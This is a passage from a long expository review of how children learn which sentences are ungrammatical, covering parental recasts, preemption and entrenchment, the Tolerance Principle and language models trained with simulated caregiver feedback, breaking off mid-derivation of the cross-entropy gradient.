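The child would have to say the sentence about 360 times, and reject it if the mother repeated it at least 58 times. If one mistake in twenty is acceptable, the critical value drops from 2.33 to 1.645 and the child needs about 180 trials. If the mother's repetition rates were as far apart as 35 and 14 percent, the stricter standard would require about 84 trials, close to Marcus's minimum, but no child says a sentence like "Don't giggle me" that many times to see how the mother responds.

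The child could keep a running total of the evidence and stop as soon as the odds reached 99 to 1, rather than fixing $n$ in advance. Starting from even odds and with the rates of 21 and 12 percent, this takes about 140 attempts on average for an ungrammatical sentence, which is still far too many for most sentences.

A better reply is that the child doesn't need to test each sentence separately, but can pool parents' replies to different sentences with the same error. Adam left out an article 2,077 times in 29 two-hour transcripts, or about 72 times per transcript. If he had counted his parents' replies to all missing articles, he would have reached 360 after about ten hours. So for common errors the feedback is not too weak, if the child groups the right sentences together. To do that, Adam would already have had to suspect that his errors had the missing article in common, rather than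 the noun, the verb or the length of the sentence. Pooling helps much less with rare errors involving particular verbs, unless the child also pools across verbs, but the verbs that matter for Baker's paradox are those that behave differently from similar verbs.

Marcus's second objection is harder to answer. No kind of noisy feedback reaches all children at all ages, yet all normal children learn their language. Much of the feedback stops years before the errors do. The difference that Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues found had disappeared by the age of three, and according to Morgan and colleagues, parents recast much less after the third year. Waller and colleagues note that children often say things like "mouses" until they are about six, and take until about ten to stop.

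Morgan and colleagues point out that Gold's informant labels wrong sentences whether or not the learner has produced them. They call this cautionary evidence, to distinguish it from corrective evidence, which arrives only after an error. The difference does not matter for Gold's learner, which has unlimited time to make every possible mistake. But a child has only a few years and makes a tiny fraction of the possible mistakes. Corrections could not prevent the rest even if parents caught every error, and no parent recites ungrammatical sentences as a warning, so something else must keep the child from making them.

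### Contrast theory

Matthew Saxton proposed in 1997 that a single reply can teach a child something, which might make parents' feedback more useful than Marcus's calculation allows. According to his contrast theory, a child who says "mouses" and immediately hears an adult say "mice" for the same thing notices that the two forms compete, and so takes the adult's form as right and its own as wrong. Hearing "mice" at some other moment would teach the child that the word exists, but would do less to show that "mouses" is wrong.

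The theory therefore predicts that children will learn more from a correct form when they hear it just after making an error than at other times. Saxton tested this with made-up irregular verbs, such as "pell" with the past tense "pold". Waller and colleagues describe two conditions. In one, children heard the correct form and then repeated it. In the other, they tried to produce the form before hearing it. Children learned better when they tried first, and a later experiment found the same over five weeks.

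Made-up verbs let the experimenter control all of the child's exposure to them. But the two conditions differ in more than contrast. A child who tries first has to search for the word, and that effort may itself help. Waller and colleagues cite similar results for adults with aphasia who were relearning the names of pictures. The children also had little to do except learn verbs, whereas a child who says "mouses" at home is usually more interested in the mice than in the word.

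In a 2005 study, Saxton, Phillip Backley and Clare Gallaway recorded 12 children in ordinary conversation, first at about two years old and again 12 weeks later. For 13 kinds of grammatical error, they tested whether children who had received more corrective replies in the first recording had improved more by the second. This was true for three of the 13. Hearing the correct forms at other times had no such effect. The result gives some support to contrast theory, because chance would produce fewer than three positive results on average in 13 tests at the usual threshold. But a general theory of how children stop making errors should hold for more than three of the 13 kinds.

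### Did recasts make Adam's grammar worse?

Several experiments from the 1970s and 1980s found that children begin to use a construction after adults recast their sentences into it. Morgan and colleagues object that these experiments measured the wrong thing, because a child who starts saying "the ball" may keep saying "ball" too. To show that recasts are corrections, researchers have to show that the share of ungrammatical forms goes down.

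Articles seemed ideal for testing whether children use corrections. Adam, Eve and Sarah treated them as optional for a long time. Adam 108 times used the same noun both with and without an article in a single turn, and he was about as likely to drop the article the second time as to add it. The children's parents often supplied the missing articles in recasts. Morgan and colleagues collected more than 9,000 uses of nouns that require an article or a similar word, and compared what the children did after recasts and after move-ons.

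Over the whole period, Adam supplied an article with his next noun 23 percent of the time after a recast and 34 percent of the time after a move-on. For Eve the figures were 29 and 37 percent. Sarah showed no reliable difference. These comparisons combine early and late recordings. If parents recast more while their children were still leaving out most articles, recasts would look harmful even if they had no effect. Morgan and colleagues therefore also compared the replies within each recording. Of 79 tests, four were significant, two in each direction, which is about what chance would produce. The children also corrected themselves no more often after recasts. This is decent evidence against a large immediate effect, though many of the recordings must have been too short to show a small one.

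The controversial analysis looked for slower effects. As the children grew older, they used more articles, and the total number of recasts they had heard also grew. Morgan and colleagues point out that the two were bound to correlate, just as grammar would correlate with the number of animal crackers a child had eaten. To get around this, they borrowed a method from economics. An economist might test whether interest rates are a leading indicator of employment by asking whether past interest rates improve a forecast that already uses past employment. Morgan and colleagues removed the steady upward trends from their data and tested whether the rate of recasts in one recording improved the forecast of a child's grammar in recordings up to 12 weeks later.

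For all three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, more recasts predicted fewer articles over the next few weeks. The effects were positive only at the longest delays, and only for Eve and Sarah. Adam's and Sarah's questions gave a similar result. Morgan and colleagues concluded that recasts do not work as corrections. They suggested that children take a recast to mean something like "That was one way of saying it. Now here's another." This is a reasonable inference for a child to make, since parents also rephrase correct sentences, including their own. It would also explain how recasts can add new forms without removing old ones.

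*Useful evidence on negative evidence* (Bohannon, Padgett and colleagues, 1996) tested the method of Morgan and colleagues on artificial data of the same kind, generated from four models in which the effect of recasts was known. In the first model, recasts were the only cause of learning; in the second, they added to other causes; in the third, they hindered learning; and in the fourth, they had no effect. The method could not distinguish the four models. Bohannon and colleagues concluded that the original short-term and long-term results could not be interpreted either way.

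This seems decisive against the claim that recasts do harm. Simulated data in which recasts do all the teaching can produce the same result, so the result is not evidence that recasts teach nothing. One likely reason for the result is that the analysis removes trends. If recasts cause steady improvement, most of their effect will be in the trend, and subtracting it leaves mainly short-term ups and downs. These may link recasts with errors simply because parents recast more in weeks when a child makes more errors. Bohannon and colleagues suggest that influence might go in both directions. However, their simulations do not show that recasts help, which leaves the question where it was before 1995.

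Waller and colleagues studied whether children use reformulations in a larger sample. Earlier corpus studies of this question had covered at most 27 children, and one had covered a single child. Their own corpus analysis, of irregular plurals, had a sample of 227. Parents reformulated errors such as "mouses" relatively seldom, the reformulations were only modestly informative, and children rarely corrected themselves straight afterwards. Waller and colleagues then ran two experiments with three- and four-year-olds, 56 in the first and 99 in the second. The children heard some plurals before they had a chance to make a mistake, and others only after they had tried to produce them. They did not always learn from their mistakes, and when they did, they learned no better than when they heard the right form first. This result is the opposite of Saxton's, and it comes from a setting meant to be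 closer to everyday life than his.

Children pay some attention to recasts. Chouinard and Clark found that they often repeat or acknowledge a reformulation, or reject it if the parent has misunderstood them. Michael Farrar's 1992 study found that 23-month-olds were two to three times more likely to imitate a small grammatical word or ending when it came in a corrective recast than in another reply. But they were also three times more likely to repeat their original error after a recast. Both results could simply mean that a recast keeps the conversation on the same sentence for another turn.

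"Mouses" and "pelled" are benign errors in Baker's sense, because a child will eventually hear "mice" whether or not they say "mouses". Even a clear demonstration that parents' replies correct such errors would therefore not resolve Baker's paradox, since it would not explain how children stop saying "Don't giggle me".

### Feedback in hundreds of thousands of utterances

Most of the older studies relied on people to judge each sentence, which kept the samples small. In *Automatic Annotation of Grammaticality in Child-Caregiver Conversations*, Nikolaus, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) finetuned language models to make these judgments, using labels from three annotators who marked whether children's utterances in 20 transcripts were grammatical in context. *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* (Fourtassi, 2026), a set of lecture slides by one of the researchers, reports that they then applied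 the method to 276,200 utterances from 321 children. The share of grammatical utterances rose steadily with age.

At least 40 percent of the children's errors left out something obligatory. In Fourtassi's example, a child says "Need some milk", the caregiver says "Hm?", and the child says "I need some milk". "Hm?" doesn't supply the correct form, so this child must have known that the sentence needed a subject. A clarification request can prompt a child to use a form they know but don't always use. It might also lower the child's confidence in a wrong form, but it can't teach a form the child hasn't learned.

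Fourtassi thinks caregivers seldom correct grammar openly but give probabilistic cues, knowingly or not, that correlate with whether a child's sentence is grammatical. This agrees with the studies of the 1980s. It is harder to establish whether the cues cause any learning in children, because each child receives every kind of feedback at once and nobody can ethically withhold one kind for years. Researchers can test this in a language model by withholding one kind of feedback during training.

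### Language models with simulated caregivers

In *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations* (2026), Nikolaus and Fourtassi first trained small language models on child-directed speech. They then trained a reward model to predict from a child's utterance whether the caregiver would ask for clarification. Finally, they used the reward model to score utterances produced by the language models, and adjusted the language models to produce more utterances that were unlikely to prompt a clarification request. In this method, called reinforcement learning, a low score serves as direct negative evidence. The resulting models produced more grammatical utterances than models trained only on child-directed speech.

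Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, used the same method to compare several kinds of feedback. Their models learned from 100,000, one million or ten million words of caregivers' speech from CHILDES, without any of the children's sentences. Each reward model learned to predict one feature of the caregiver's next reply:

- **communicative feedback**: whether the caregiver acknowledged the utterance ("okay") or asked for clarification ("what?");
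- **structural alignment**: how far the reply reused the child's sequence of word classes;
- **semantic contingency**: how close the reply was in meaning to what the child had said;
- **affective feedback**: how warm or approving the reply was.

A separate classifier, trained on judgments of children's speech, then scored up to 10,000 new utterances from each run. The results below are percentage-point changes in the estimated probability that an utterance is grammatical, compared with the same model before the feedback. They are adjusted for utterance length and nonsense words.

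| Reward | One million words | Ten million words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Clarification requests | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledgments | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Affective feedback | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Semantic contingency | −9.2 | −6.1 |

Warmth did not help, which fits Brown and Hanlon's finding that parents' approval has little to do with grammar. Clarification requests helped, as they had in the earlier experiment. Recasts probably explain a good part of the contrast between structural alignment and semantic contingency.

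Liu and colleagues measured alignment by listing the pairs of neighboring word classes in each sentence and dividing the number of shared pairs by the number in the longer list. "See ball" contains one pair, verb and noun. The recast "See the ball" contains two, verb and article, then article and noun. They share none, so the alignment is zero. If the child says "See the ball" and the parent repeats it exactly, the alignment is one. A recast that fills in a missing word therefore tends to lower alignment, and missing words are the most common kind of error. But "See ball" and "See the ball" mean nearly the same thing, so the recast scores high on semantic contingency. A model that learns to elicit replies close in meaning will learn to produce the sentences that parents recast.

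Liu and colleagues give this second half of the explanation themselves. They explain alignment more generally, by saying that competent speakers are more likely to reuse a structure when it is well formed. Either way, the same recast can discourage an error or reward it, depending on what the learner takes to be a good reply. Morgan and colleagues had worried about this in children, since a child who says "See ball" and hears "See the ball" as agreement is encouraged to keep saying "See ball".

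The experiments answer part of Marcus's objection. A noisy signal did make the models' utterances more grammatical, because the reward model combined the replies to many different utterances instead of testing one sentence at a time. But it combined them across all the children in the data, while a child has only its own conversations. Liu and colleagues also built the reward model from DeBERTa, which Microsoft had already trained on a large amount of text, so it could recognize a missing article or a misplaced verb as a pattern from the beginning. That earlier training had already done most of what is hardest for a child, working out which of its sentences belong together. The result shows that caregivers' replies contain usable information about grammar, but not whether a two-year-old could extract it.

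It is also somewhat unclear what the models learned. Researchers usually test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The dogs in the park are jumping" and "The dog in the park are jumping". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. On two large collections of such pairs, BLiMP and Zorro (a version adapted to children's vocabulary), none of the caregiver rewards reliably raised scores above those of the models that had no feedback. Nikolaus and Fourtassi had found the same for clarification requests.

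One explanation is that the models didn't learn any new grammar and only switched to sentences that are easier to get right. After training on structural alignment, they produced utterances like "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey". A speaker who keeps to this pattern will make few mistakes, even without having unlearned any. The models still produced "we are a good boy", which follows the same pattern but wrongly uses a singular noun after "we".

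The other explanation is that the tests measure the wrong errors. Fourtassi points out that BLiMP and Zorro do not target the errors children mostly make, such as leaving words out, and feedback can act only on errors that the learner produces. Liu and colleagues found that an ideal reward improved both the models' own sentences and their scores on the pairs, but they had trained that reward on the labeled sentences from BLiMP and Zorro, which makes it much more like Gold's informant than like a parent. They consider the question open and propose building new tests from the errors that children and models make. Until such tests exist, the safer reading is that caregiver-like feedback changes which sentences a model tends to produce. There is no good evidence yet that it changes which sentences the model treats as possible.

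Feedback can also concern skills other than grammar. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), Jonas Mayer Martins and colleagues had a small model write stories and a larger one rate them for readability, coherence and creativity. One million words of this practice improved the small model's storytelling as much as 410 million words of ordinary pretraining. Such ratings are far more informative than "Hm?", and the larger model can keep supplying them. The result suggests that direct feedback on a skill can greatly reduce the input a learner needs to improve at it. Parents rarely give feedback of that quality on grammar, but a child who never receives it still has evidence from which sentences other people say and which they don't.

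## How children could learn from what they never hear

In *Lectures on Government and Binding* (1981), Chomsky briefly suggested that children might manage without corrections by using indirect negative evidence. He restricted this to structures that a child would expect to hear in fairly simple sentences. The restriction matters because children never hear most grammatical sentences either. Much of the later research has tried to establish what a child could reasonably expect to hear.

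Anatol Stefanowitsch proposed a way to calculate this in 2008. Boyd and Goldberg (2011), in *Learning What NOT to Say*, give his example, the verb "say" in the pattern of "told Bill a story". His corpus contained 136,551 verbs in all, including 3,333 uses of "say", and the pattern occurred 1,824 times. If verbs and patterns combined at random, the number of times "say" appeared in the pattern would be about

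$$\frac{1{,}824 \times 3{,}333}{136{,}551} \approx 44.5$$

The actual count was zero. With an expected count of 44.5, the probability of getting zero by chance is roughly $e^{-44.5}$, or less than one in ten billion billion.

The same calculation shows why most absences are uninformative. A verb that occurred only 20 times in this corpus would have an expected count of about 0.27 in the pattern, so it would be missing from it about three times in four even if it were grammatical there. For a whole sentence, such as "My aunt told the dentist a story about ferrets", the expected count is practically zero, so its absence carries no information.

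### The size principle

The size principle, by which randomly drawn sentences favor the smaller of two languages that fit them, gives a more general answer. Suppose that a possible grammar $h$ allows $|h|$ different forms and that speakers choose among them at random, each equally often. If the grammar allows every form in a sample of $n$ observations, the probability of the sample is

$$P(\text{sample} \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

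A grammar that allows more forms spreads its probability more thinly. If a narrow grammar allows 10 forms and a broad one allows 20, each observation that fits both is twice as likely under the narrow grammar. After ten such observations, the evidence favors the narrow grammar by $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1. A child who started by thinking the broad grammar a hundred times more likely would now prefer the narrow one by about ten to one. A child who wrongly settles on the narrow grammar can recover, because a single form from outside it rules it out.

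Real verbs don't appear in all their patterns equally often. Suppose verbs like "tell", which allow both "told Bill a story" and "told a story to Bill", appear in the first pattern with probability $q$. If "donate" were a verb of this kind, the probability of hearing it $n$ times and never in the first pattern would be $(1-q)^n$. If $q$ is one half, hearing "donate" ten times, never in that pattern, gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that it does not allow the pattern. If $q$ is one twentieth, the same ten uses give odds of less than 2 to 1, and the child needs about 90 uses to reach 100 to 1.

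The child therefore has to estimate $q$ from other verbs. Perfors and colleagues built a Bayesian learner that does this. It learns how each verb behaves and how much verbs tend to differ from one another, and it relies on the second for verbs that are rare in its input.

The formula also assumes that the speaker had a choice. Someone who says "She donates every Christmas" has no occasion to say "donated the museum a painting", so it isn't obvious that this use should count toward $n$. Entrenchment and preemption differ mainly on whether it does.

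### Entrenchment and preemption

Martin Braine and Patricia Brooks, who proposed the entrenchment hypothesis in 1995, count every use of the verb in any familiar pattern. Adele Goldberg, the best-known advocate of preemption, counts a use only if the speaker could have expressed the same message with the missing pattern and chose another one. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, write Goldberg's idea as a probability. Pattern B preempts pattern A for a verb $v$ to the extent that

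$$P(B \mid \text{context suited to } A,\ v)$$

is high.

| Missing form | Uses that count under both hypotheses | Uses that count only under entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| "Mom laughed the baby" | "Mom made the baby laugh" | "The baby laughed" |
| "John donated the museum a painting" | "John donated a painting to the museum" | "John donates every Christmas" |
| "The magician disappeared the rabbit" | "The magician made the rabbit disappear" | "The rabbit disappeared" |

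Wang and colleagues point out that preempting uses are a strict subset of entrenching uses, because every preempting use contains the verb.

Even under preemption, hearing "donated a painting to the museum" once is only weak evidence against "donated the museum a painting". The two patterns differ slightly in emphasis, so the speaker may have wanted to stress the museum, or may have made a mistake. Boyd and Goldberg therefore describe preemption as statistical. The child needs to hear the "to" pattern repeatedly in situations that would have suited the other pattern at least as well.

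Entrenchment and preemption often make the same prediction. Under both hypotheses, "disappeared the rabbit" should sound worse than "vanished the rabbit". Entrenchment predicts this because "disappear" is the more common verb, and preemption because "disappear" is also more common in the competing pattern with "make". Boyd and Goldberg found "make" with "disappear" about ten times as often as "make" with "vanish" in a 400-million-word corpus of American English. Other verbs could separate the hypotheses. In the counts by Wang and colleagues, "sleep" occurs almost five times as often as "laugh" (8,614 uses), but it appears in the pattern "made the baby sleep" only 33 times, a third as often as "laugh" does. Entrenchment therefore predicts that "Mom slept the baby" should sound worse than "Mom laughed the baby", and preemption predicts the reverse.

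Boyd and Goldberg's main objection to entrenchment is that speakers freely use some very common verbs in new ways. They found sentences such as "The python coughed her back out" and "Aladar swam his friends to the mainland". People have heard "cough" and "swim" many times without an object, so if entrenchment were right, these sentences should sound bad, but they don't. Preemption can explain this, because "She coughed" doesn't express the same message as "coughed her back out" and so doesn't compete with it. Robenalt and Goldberg (2015), in *Judgment evidence for statistical preemption*, tested the idea with acceptability ratings. Where English has a ready alternative, as it does for "disappear a rabbit", people rated the sentence lower if its verb was more common. Where it has none, frequency made no difference, and people found it as acceptable for a lifeguard to "swim" children to shore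 as to "backstroke" them there.

Perek and Goldberg (2017) found that learners of an artificial language extend a verb to a new pattern when they need that pattern to express their message better, but avoid doing so when they have learned through preemption that the verb is restricted.

### Ratings of real verbs

Brooks, Tomasello and colleagues (1999), in *Young children's overgeneralizations with fixed transitivity verbs*, showed 72 children puppets performing four actions. For each action they used two English verbs with similar meanings, one more familiar to young children than the other, and then asked questions that invited errors such as "I disappeared it". In all three age groups (three, four to five, and eight years), children made more errors with the less familiar verbs. The experimenters took this as support for entrenchment, but a child who knows "disappear" well has probably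 also heard "make it disappear" more often.

Later studies tried to separate preemption from entrenchment by counting how often verbs occur. In *Preemption versus Entrenchment* (2015), Ben Ambridge and colleagues asked people aged 5–6, 9–10 and 18–22 to rate errors in various patterns, such as "Daddy giggled the baby". Ratings did not depend on how common the verb was in the closest competing pattern, but among the older children and the adults they did depend on how common it was overall. Robenalt and Goldberg found the opposite in the same year.

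The result may partly reflect how the study measured preemption. It counted one competing pattern per error, but parents can also say "got the baby to giggle", "had the baby giggling" or "tickled the baby". The counts for a single pattern can also be tiny, such as the 15 occurrences of "make" with "smile" in all of English CHILDES. A verb's total frequency might therefore be a better guide to how much preempting evidence a person has heard than a direct count of that evidence.

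Ambridge, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Both Preemption and Entrenchment in the Retreat from Verb Overgeneralization*, reanalyzed data from earlier papers that had seemed to contradict one another. They measured how strongly each verb is associated with its usual pattern compared with other verbs, rather than how often it occurs in that pattern. Preemption and entrenchment each almost always predicted the ratings when tested alone. When both were included in the same analysis, their effects could rarely be separated, because verbs that score high on one measure tend to score high on the other.

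The prefix "un-" gives a cleaner comparison. English speakers say "unroll" but not "unclose". Here the preempting evidence isn't a subset of the entrenching evidence, because the word that competes with "unclose" is "open", which doesn't contain "close". Ambridge (2012), in *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?*, had 36 children and 18 adults rate the "un-" forms of 48 verbs. Participants rated the ungrammatical forms lower when the plain verb was common, as entrenchment predicts, and when the alternatives were common, as preemption predicts. Ambridge, Barak and colleagues found both effects again in their reanalysis and in a new experiment with adults. Both effects were reliable across all the studies they combined, and preemption seemed to grow stronger with age.

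These "un-" forms are the best evidence that entrenchment has an effect of its own. They are weaker evidence that one sentence pattern can preempt another, because "open" replaces "unclose" much as "went" replaces "goed", and hardly anyone doubts that one word can block another.

*Effects of Both Preemption and Entrenchment* concludes that neither preemption nor entrenchment is likely to be a separate mechanism, and that both probably result from speakers' attempts to find words for what they mean. *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure* (2020) built a model based on this idea. It also collected ratings of sentences such as "Someone laughed the man" from children and adults who spoke English, Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese or K'iche', a Mayan language. Frequency and verb meaning both affected the ratings in every language except K'iche', for which the data were unreliable. A single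 learning rule reproduced all the effects, and its predictions correlated with people's ratings at about 0.75 for verbs it had learned and about 0.50 for verbs it had not. Such a rule makes the choice between preemption and entrenchment less important, but it still has to give the right weight to sentences that do not compete with the error.

### Experiments with invented words

An experimenter who invents a word can control every use of it that a child hears. Brooks and Tomasello (1999), in *How Children Constrain Their Argument Structure Constructions*, taught two invented verbs to 96 children, 32 each at the ages of two and a half, four and a half, and six to seven. Each child heard one verb with an object ("Ernie's meeking the car") and the other without. Half of the children also heard an alternative, such as "It's getting meeked". When an experimenter asked "What's happening with the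 car?", these children could answer with the alternative instead of extending the verb to "It's meeking". Among children of four and a half and older, those who had heard alternatives extended the verbs less. Boyd and Goldberg report that six- and seven-year-olds who had heard "Ernie's making the cow cham" were less than half as likely to say "Ernie chammed the cow" as those who had not.

The two-and-a-half-year-olds showed no such effect, so preemption can hardly explain how the youngest children avoid errors. For the older children, the experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation. A child who has just heard "It's getting meeked" may repeat it because it is convenient, without thinking that "It's meeking" is wrong.

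Boyd and Goldberg's own experiments used adjectives. English speakers say "the sleepy boy" but avoid "the asleep boy", "the afraid child" and "the afloat ship". Students at Princeton watched slides in which one of two animals moved toward a star, and described what they saw. A label such as "asleep", or an invented one such as "ablim", distinguished the two animals, so a student could say either "The ablim cow moved to the star" or "The cow that's ablim moved to the star". Each of the three experiments used a new group of about 20 students, who first watched the experimenter do a few examples. Only these examples differed between the groups.

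| Examples that the students heard first | Share of invented a-adjectives placed before the noun |
|---|---|
| No a-adjectives | 62% |
| "The pig that was ablim moved to the star" | 24% |
| "The hamster that's ablim and proud of himself moved to the star" | 89% |

The last two groups both heard two invented adjectives three times each, always after the noun. If all uses of a word counted equally, as entrenchment requires, the two groups should have behaved alike. But "proud of himself" can't come before a noun, so an experimenter using the longer phrase had no choice about where to put "ablim". The students evidently took this into account. Those in the second group put the two familiar invented adjectives before the noun only 20 percent of the time and the two unfamiliar ones only 28 percent of the time, so they had also learned something about the whole class.

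The third group's 89 percent overstates the contrast somewhat, because that group put all kinds of adjectives before the noun more often than the first group did. More seriously, the participants were adults who already knew how "asleep" and "afraid" behave. Six sentences were enough to persuade them that "ablim" belongs with these words, but a child must first learn that the class exists. Boyd and Goldberg acknowledge this, but they cite evidence that even infants can discount an uninformative example. György Gergely and colleagues showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a light with her head. A week later, the infants mostly copied her if her hands had been free, but used their own hands if hers had been busy holding a blanket.

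The most direct comparison of preemption and entrenchment comes from artificial languages. In Samara, Wonnacott and Ambridge's *Statistical learning of restricted generalizations in an artificial language*, 80 adults learned a language in which each sentence consisted of a verb and one of two particles, "gos" or "kem". They heard "chila gos" and "tombat kem" 64 times each, but never "chila kem" or "tombat gos". They heard a third verb, "coomo", 32 times with each particle.

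All the learners heard the same sentences equally often, but the particles had different meanings for different learners. In the preemption version, both particles described someone acting on an object, as in "he dropped the ball" and "he made the ball drop". So whenever Freddie said "chila gos", he could have said "chila kem" and meant nearly the same thing. In the entrenchment version, "gos" described someone acting on an object, and "kem" described the object moving by itself, as in "the ball dropped". The learners then rated sentences spoken by another frog. If they had learned anything from never hearing "chila kem", they should have rated it below "panjol kem", whose verb was new to them.

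In the preemption version they did, with a Bayes factor of 138.92, meaning the data were about 139 times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none. In the entrenchment version the Bayes factor was 0.09, meaning the data were about 11 times as likely if there was no effect.

Anna Samara and colleagues then reported five experiments of this kind, with children as well as adults, in *Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment* (2025). All five found preemption but not entrenchment, and three gave positive evidence that entrenchment had no effect. This is the strongest evidence so far on how learners use what they never hear, because the verbs' frequencies were the same in both versions and could not have caused the difference.

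The experiments do not entirely rule out entrenchment. In the entrenchment version, the learners never heard about anything doing the "chila" action by itself, so they had a good reason not to expect "chila kem", which would have had nothing to describe. Children hear "laugh" for years in all kinds of situations, and a weak effect could build up. A small entrenchment effect in ratings of real verbs is compatible with no measurable effect after 192 training trials.

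Second-language learners provide a test with a real language. Tachihara and Goldberg (2022), in *Language learners' unacceptability judgments improve with repeated exposure to acceptable sentences*, studied Princeton students who were taking Spanish classes. They chose four kinds of sentence that students often get wrong, including the choice between "ser" and "estar", the two verbs for "to be". On three successive days, one group read correct sentences of two kinds, and another group read correct sentences of the other two. Nobody told them what was wrong. Afterward, on a scale from 0 to 100, they rated incorrect sentences 3.88 points lower if they had read the correct counterparts. Before the training, the students had rated correct sentences about 24 points above incorrect ones, so three days of reading added perhaps a sixth to that gap. The students did not slow down on incorrect sentences,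 either before or after the training.

Tachihara and Goldberg had predicted that intermediate students would benefit most, because beginners don't know enough to expect the wrong form and advanced students already reject it. The effect was 6.25 points for intermediate students and not significant for the other two groups, although the difference between intermediate and advanced students could easily be due to chance. The full version, *Learning Unacceptability* (2025), also reports a significant effect, particularly for intermediate students. The study shows that people can learn that a sentence is wrong by reading only correct ones. It is weaker evidence that they learn this through preemption, because no group read the same words equally often in sentences that did not compete with the errors. University students who have studied grammar rules are also quite different from three-year-olds.

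### Verb classes

Pinker's explanation, from his 1989 book *Learnability and Cognition*, is based on verb meaning. He distinguished broad classes of verbs from the narrow classes within them. A broad class contains every verb whose meaning is roughly compatible with a pattern, but only some of its narrow classes allow the pattern. For "Dad boiled some water", the broad class might be all verbs for things a person could bring about. The pattern is allowed for verbs of moving in a particular manner ("roll", "bounce"), but not for verbs of moving in a particular direction ("fall"), going out of existence ("disappear"), or acts that come from within a person ("laugh"). A child who relies on the broad class will say "Don't giggle me". According to Sun's summary in *Retreat from overgeneralization errors*, the child stops making such errors by learning the narrow classes.

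This requires only positive evidence. Once children have heard "rolled the ball", they can extend the pattern to other verbs that describe a manner of moving. If they never hear any verb like "laugh" with an object in this causative sense, they have no reason to extend the pattern to verbs of that class.

The proposal has good experimental support. Brooks and Tomasello gave one invented verb a meaning from a class that allows both patterns and the other a meaning from a class that doesn't, and children from four and a half onward respected the difference. In studies from 2008 onward, Ambridge and colleagues found that children judge even new verbs according to their meanings. Neither entrenchment nor preemption of the individual verb could explain this, because the children had no earlier uses of it to learn from.

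But meaning doesn't explain all of the data. "Disappear" and "vanish" belong to the same narrow class, yet "disappeared the rabbit" sounds worse than "vanished the rabbit". Boyd and Goldberg add that "She told him the news" is fine while "She explained him the news" is not, and that even if "explain" carried some hidden mark, the child would still have to learn which verbs have it. Sun questions whether children would learn the broad classes before the narrow ones, as Pinker's account requires. A program that sorted verbs into classes from text had more difficulty forming the broad classes. However, the program had only text, and a child who watches people fall and laugh has a better chance of seeing what such verbs have in common.

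### The Tolerance Principle

The linguist Charles Yang goes further and argues that children don't need indirect negative evidence at all. In *The Price of Linguistic Productivity* (2016), he proposes that children decide whether to adopt a rule by counting its exceptions. A rule that could apply to $N$ words survives if the number of exceptions, $e$, satisfies

$$e \le \frac{N}{\ln N}$$

Yang derives this Tolerance Principle from the time it takes to find a word's form. He assumes that a speaker with a rule first searches the list of exceptions, from most to least common, and applies the rule only if the word isn't there. A regular word therefore takes $e$ steps. A speaker without a rule searches a list of all $N$ words. If the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on, this search takes about $N/\ln N$ steps on average. The rule saves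 time roughly when $e$ is smaller than $N/\ln N$.

With nine words, the limit is 9/2.2, or about 4.1 exceptions. Kathryn Schuler, Yang and Elissa Newport tested this in 2016 by teaching children nine invented nouns and their plurals. The children put an ending on new nouns when five of the nine nouns took it and four were exceptions, but mostly did not when three took it and six were exceptions.

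Applied to Baker's paradox, the principle could explain both why children make errors and why they stop. Suppose that a young child knows 50 verbs of giving and telling and has heard 40 of them in the pattern of "told Bill a story". The other ten are within the limit of 12.8, so the child extends the pattern to every verb in the group and says "I said her no". A few years later the child knows 100 such verbs and has heard 65 of them in the pattern. The other 35 exceed the new limit of 21.7, so the child drops the rule. The child keeps using the 65 verbs in the pattern and looks for a smaller group in which a rule still works, perhaps one of Pinker's narrow classes. The child never has to notice that "donated the museum a painting" is missing.

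Yang criticized Boyd and Goldberg in *Negative Knowledge from Positive Evidence* (2015). Using counts of speech to children, he argued that a child learns very little from never hearing "the asleep cat", because many ordinary adjectives don't appear before a noun in that speech either. Children could instead notice that "asleep" and "afraid" behave like "here", "out" and prepositional phrases, which don't go before nouns. The resemblance is plausible because "asleep" comes from the Old English phrase "on sleep". Children may well first form the class this way, but that doesn't explain why "the pig that was ablim" changed what the students did and "ablim and proud of himself" did not.

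Yang's account still relies on absence, because the 35 verbs that undermine the rule are verbs the child has *not* heard in the pattern. But absence now counts against the rule as a whole, and a child without the rule has no particular reason to reject one unheard form more firmly than another. The frog language is a problem for this view. Its learners rated "chila kem" below "panjol kem", although they had heard neither, but only when the two particles meant nearly the same thing. The number of verbs that took each particle was the same in both versions, so a principle that only counts verbs can't explain the difference.

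Preemption doesn't easily explain how children learn about rare verbs. "Make" is used with "smile" only fifteen times in 5 million utterances, so not many children could learn from those uses that "smiled the baby" is wrong. But evidence about some words may carry over to others. What the students in Boyd and Goldberg's study learned from two adjectives affected how they used two others. If children group verbs by meaning, as Pinker proposed, evidence from a common verb such as "laugh" could also keep them from making this mistake with "smile".

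## How language models learn which sentences are not said

To learn from an absence, a learner has to expect something and notice that it did not come. *A Theory of Language Learning* (2021) suggests that children do this by comparing what they hear with what they would have said themselves. A child who would have said "goed" and hears "went" gets positive evidence for "went" and negative evidence for "goed" at once. A language model in pretraining undergoes a similar comparison at every token, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token before the training program checks which one came.

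### One training step

The model computes a score $a_i$ for each token $i$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Let $y_i$ be 1 for the token that comes next in the text and 0 for every other token. The loss at this point, also called the cross-entropy, can then be written as

$$L = -\sum_i y_i \log p_i$$

Only the term for the token that came is not zero. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each score goes up:

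$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = p_i - y_i$$

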